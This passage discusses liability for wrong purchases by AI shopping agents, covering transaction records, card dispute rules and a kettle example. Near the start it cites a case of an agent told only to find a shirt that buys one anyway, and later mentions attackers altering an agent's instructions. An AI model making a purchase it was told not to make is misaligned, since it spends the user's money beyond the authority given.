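A record helps only if it connects the instruction to the purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of an agent that is asked to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Each record may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to that task.

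Luitel proposes a reference number that travels with every request, and signed limits that the shop checks before it accepts the order. AP2 provides some of this, but Luitel notes that it doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long each company must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep real-time records, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

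How much a record proves also depends on how the instruction was worded. The table assumes the agent bought the stovetop kettle for $38 and that American Express's protection was available under its published conditions.

| Instruction the user approved | What the record proves | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One electric kettle, at most $40 | The agent bought the wrong type | Eligible, once the user has started a return |
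| One kettle, at most $40 | The agent followed the instruction | Not eligible |
| A really nice kettle | Nothing that an outsider can check | American Express may refuse |

In the second case, the record counts against the user, who may have thought it obvious that the kettle should be electric. An analysis on Mondaq gives a similar example of a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and check in the bags again. Another analysis on Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized", meaning that the user delegated something to a genuine agent but the result is outside what the user expected.

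Even conclusive proof of an agent's mistake doesn't guarantee a refund. Suppose the record shows that the user asked for an electric kettle and the agent bought something else. Under the US card rules, cardholders are still liable when someone they allowed to use the card exceeds that permission, so the proof may not help against the bank. The shop can say that it received a valid order and delivered it. The agent's provider has the weakest defense, but the user still needs a contract or legal rule that makes the provider pay, and few people will go to court over $38. American Express's promise is valuable because it commits the company to pay once the mistake is proven.

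Records are more decisive when the parties disagree about what kind of case they have. For example, records can show that an attacker changed the instruction, so what looked like the agent's error may be fraud. Musat (2026), in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*, reports that American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud. Records can also protect a shop when a customer approved the stovetop kettle and later regretted it. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said 'Buy'?*, advise companies to check whether their contracts give them access to the agent's logs, because they can't use evidence that another company refuses to share.

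### Who should bear the loss

When an agent buys the wrong thing and a return doesn't recover all the money, someone has to bear the remaining cost. Greenwood, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, finds arguments for holding the consumer, the agent or the merchant responsible, but no definitive ruling on which of them is. The issuer could also be held responsible.

The argument for making the user bear the loss is that the user chose the agent, gave it the card and wrote the instruction. The user can also set a low limit or insist on confirming each purchase. If someone else always paid, people would have less reason to write "electric" when they mean it, and some would claim the agent had made a mistake so they could return things they no longer wanted. But a user can't inspect or repair the model. Realtid also quotes the marketing professor Kacy Kim as saying that consumers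 approve goals rather than every click.

The merchant can often limit the loss most cheaply, since it can stop the parcel or sell the kettle to someone else. It also writes the product page and the return terms. If the page hid that the kettle needs a stove, the merchant should pay. But if the page was clear, the merchant filled the order as placed and could not have known what the user told the agent.

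Merchants may still end up paying. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that an issuer that reimburses a cardholder can pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder properly authorised the payment. Merchants that expect to lose such disputes are likely to block agents. Large merchants may be able to shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

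The agent's provider controls the model, the confirmation step and the logs. It sees errors across all its users and can fix a common one for everyone. It can also spread the cost of errors across all orders. If 2% of orders were wrong and each left an unrecoverable loss of $8, covering the losses would cost the provider an average of 16 cents per order. If the full $38 were lost each time, the average would be 76 cents. The 2% error rate is invented, but the example suggests that covering small purchases needn't be expensive.

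A provider can fairly object to paying when the user gave vague instructions or changed their mind. A provider that has to pay might also ask for confirmation so often that users stop reading the requests. Some agents have no provider to pay, such as an open-source program the user runs at home. According to Mondaq, US law leaves most of this dispute to contracts and general legal principles, which courts would apply case by case.

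The card issuer already handles disputes and can spread losses over millions of customers. It may also want to pay some claims to attract users, as American Express seems to. But it sees little of the agent's reasoning, and if the law made it pay for every mistake, it could refuse agents' purchases. Mint reports that JPMorgan Chase already blocks agents when customers share their card details with them.

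Liability for a wrong purchase could sensibly depend on the kind of mistake. The agent's provider should pay when there is a clear record that the user asked for an electric kettle and the agent bought a stovetop one. The user should pay when the instruction allowed either, and the shop should pay when its page was misleading. For the user's convenience, the card issuer could refund the money first and then recover it from whoever was responsible.

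Card disputes are poorly suited to this because they run between the cardholder, the banks and the merchant, and don't normally include the agent's provider. In principles published in September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, found the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" and wrote that dispute processes leave out some of the parties involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). Until that changes, a chargeback for the stovetop kettle will usually take the money from the shop, even if the agent made the mistake.
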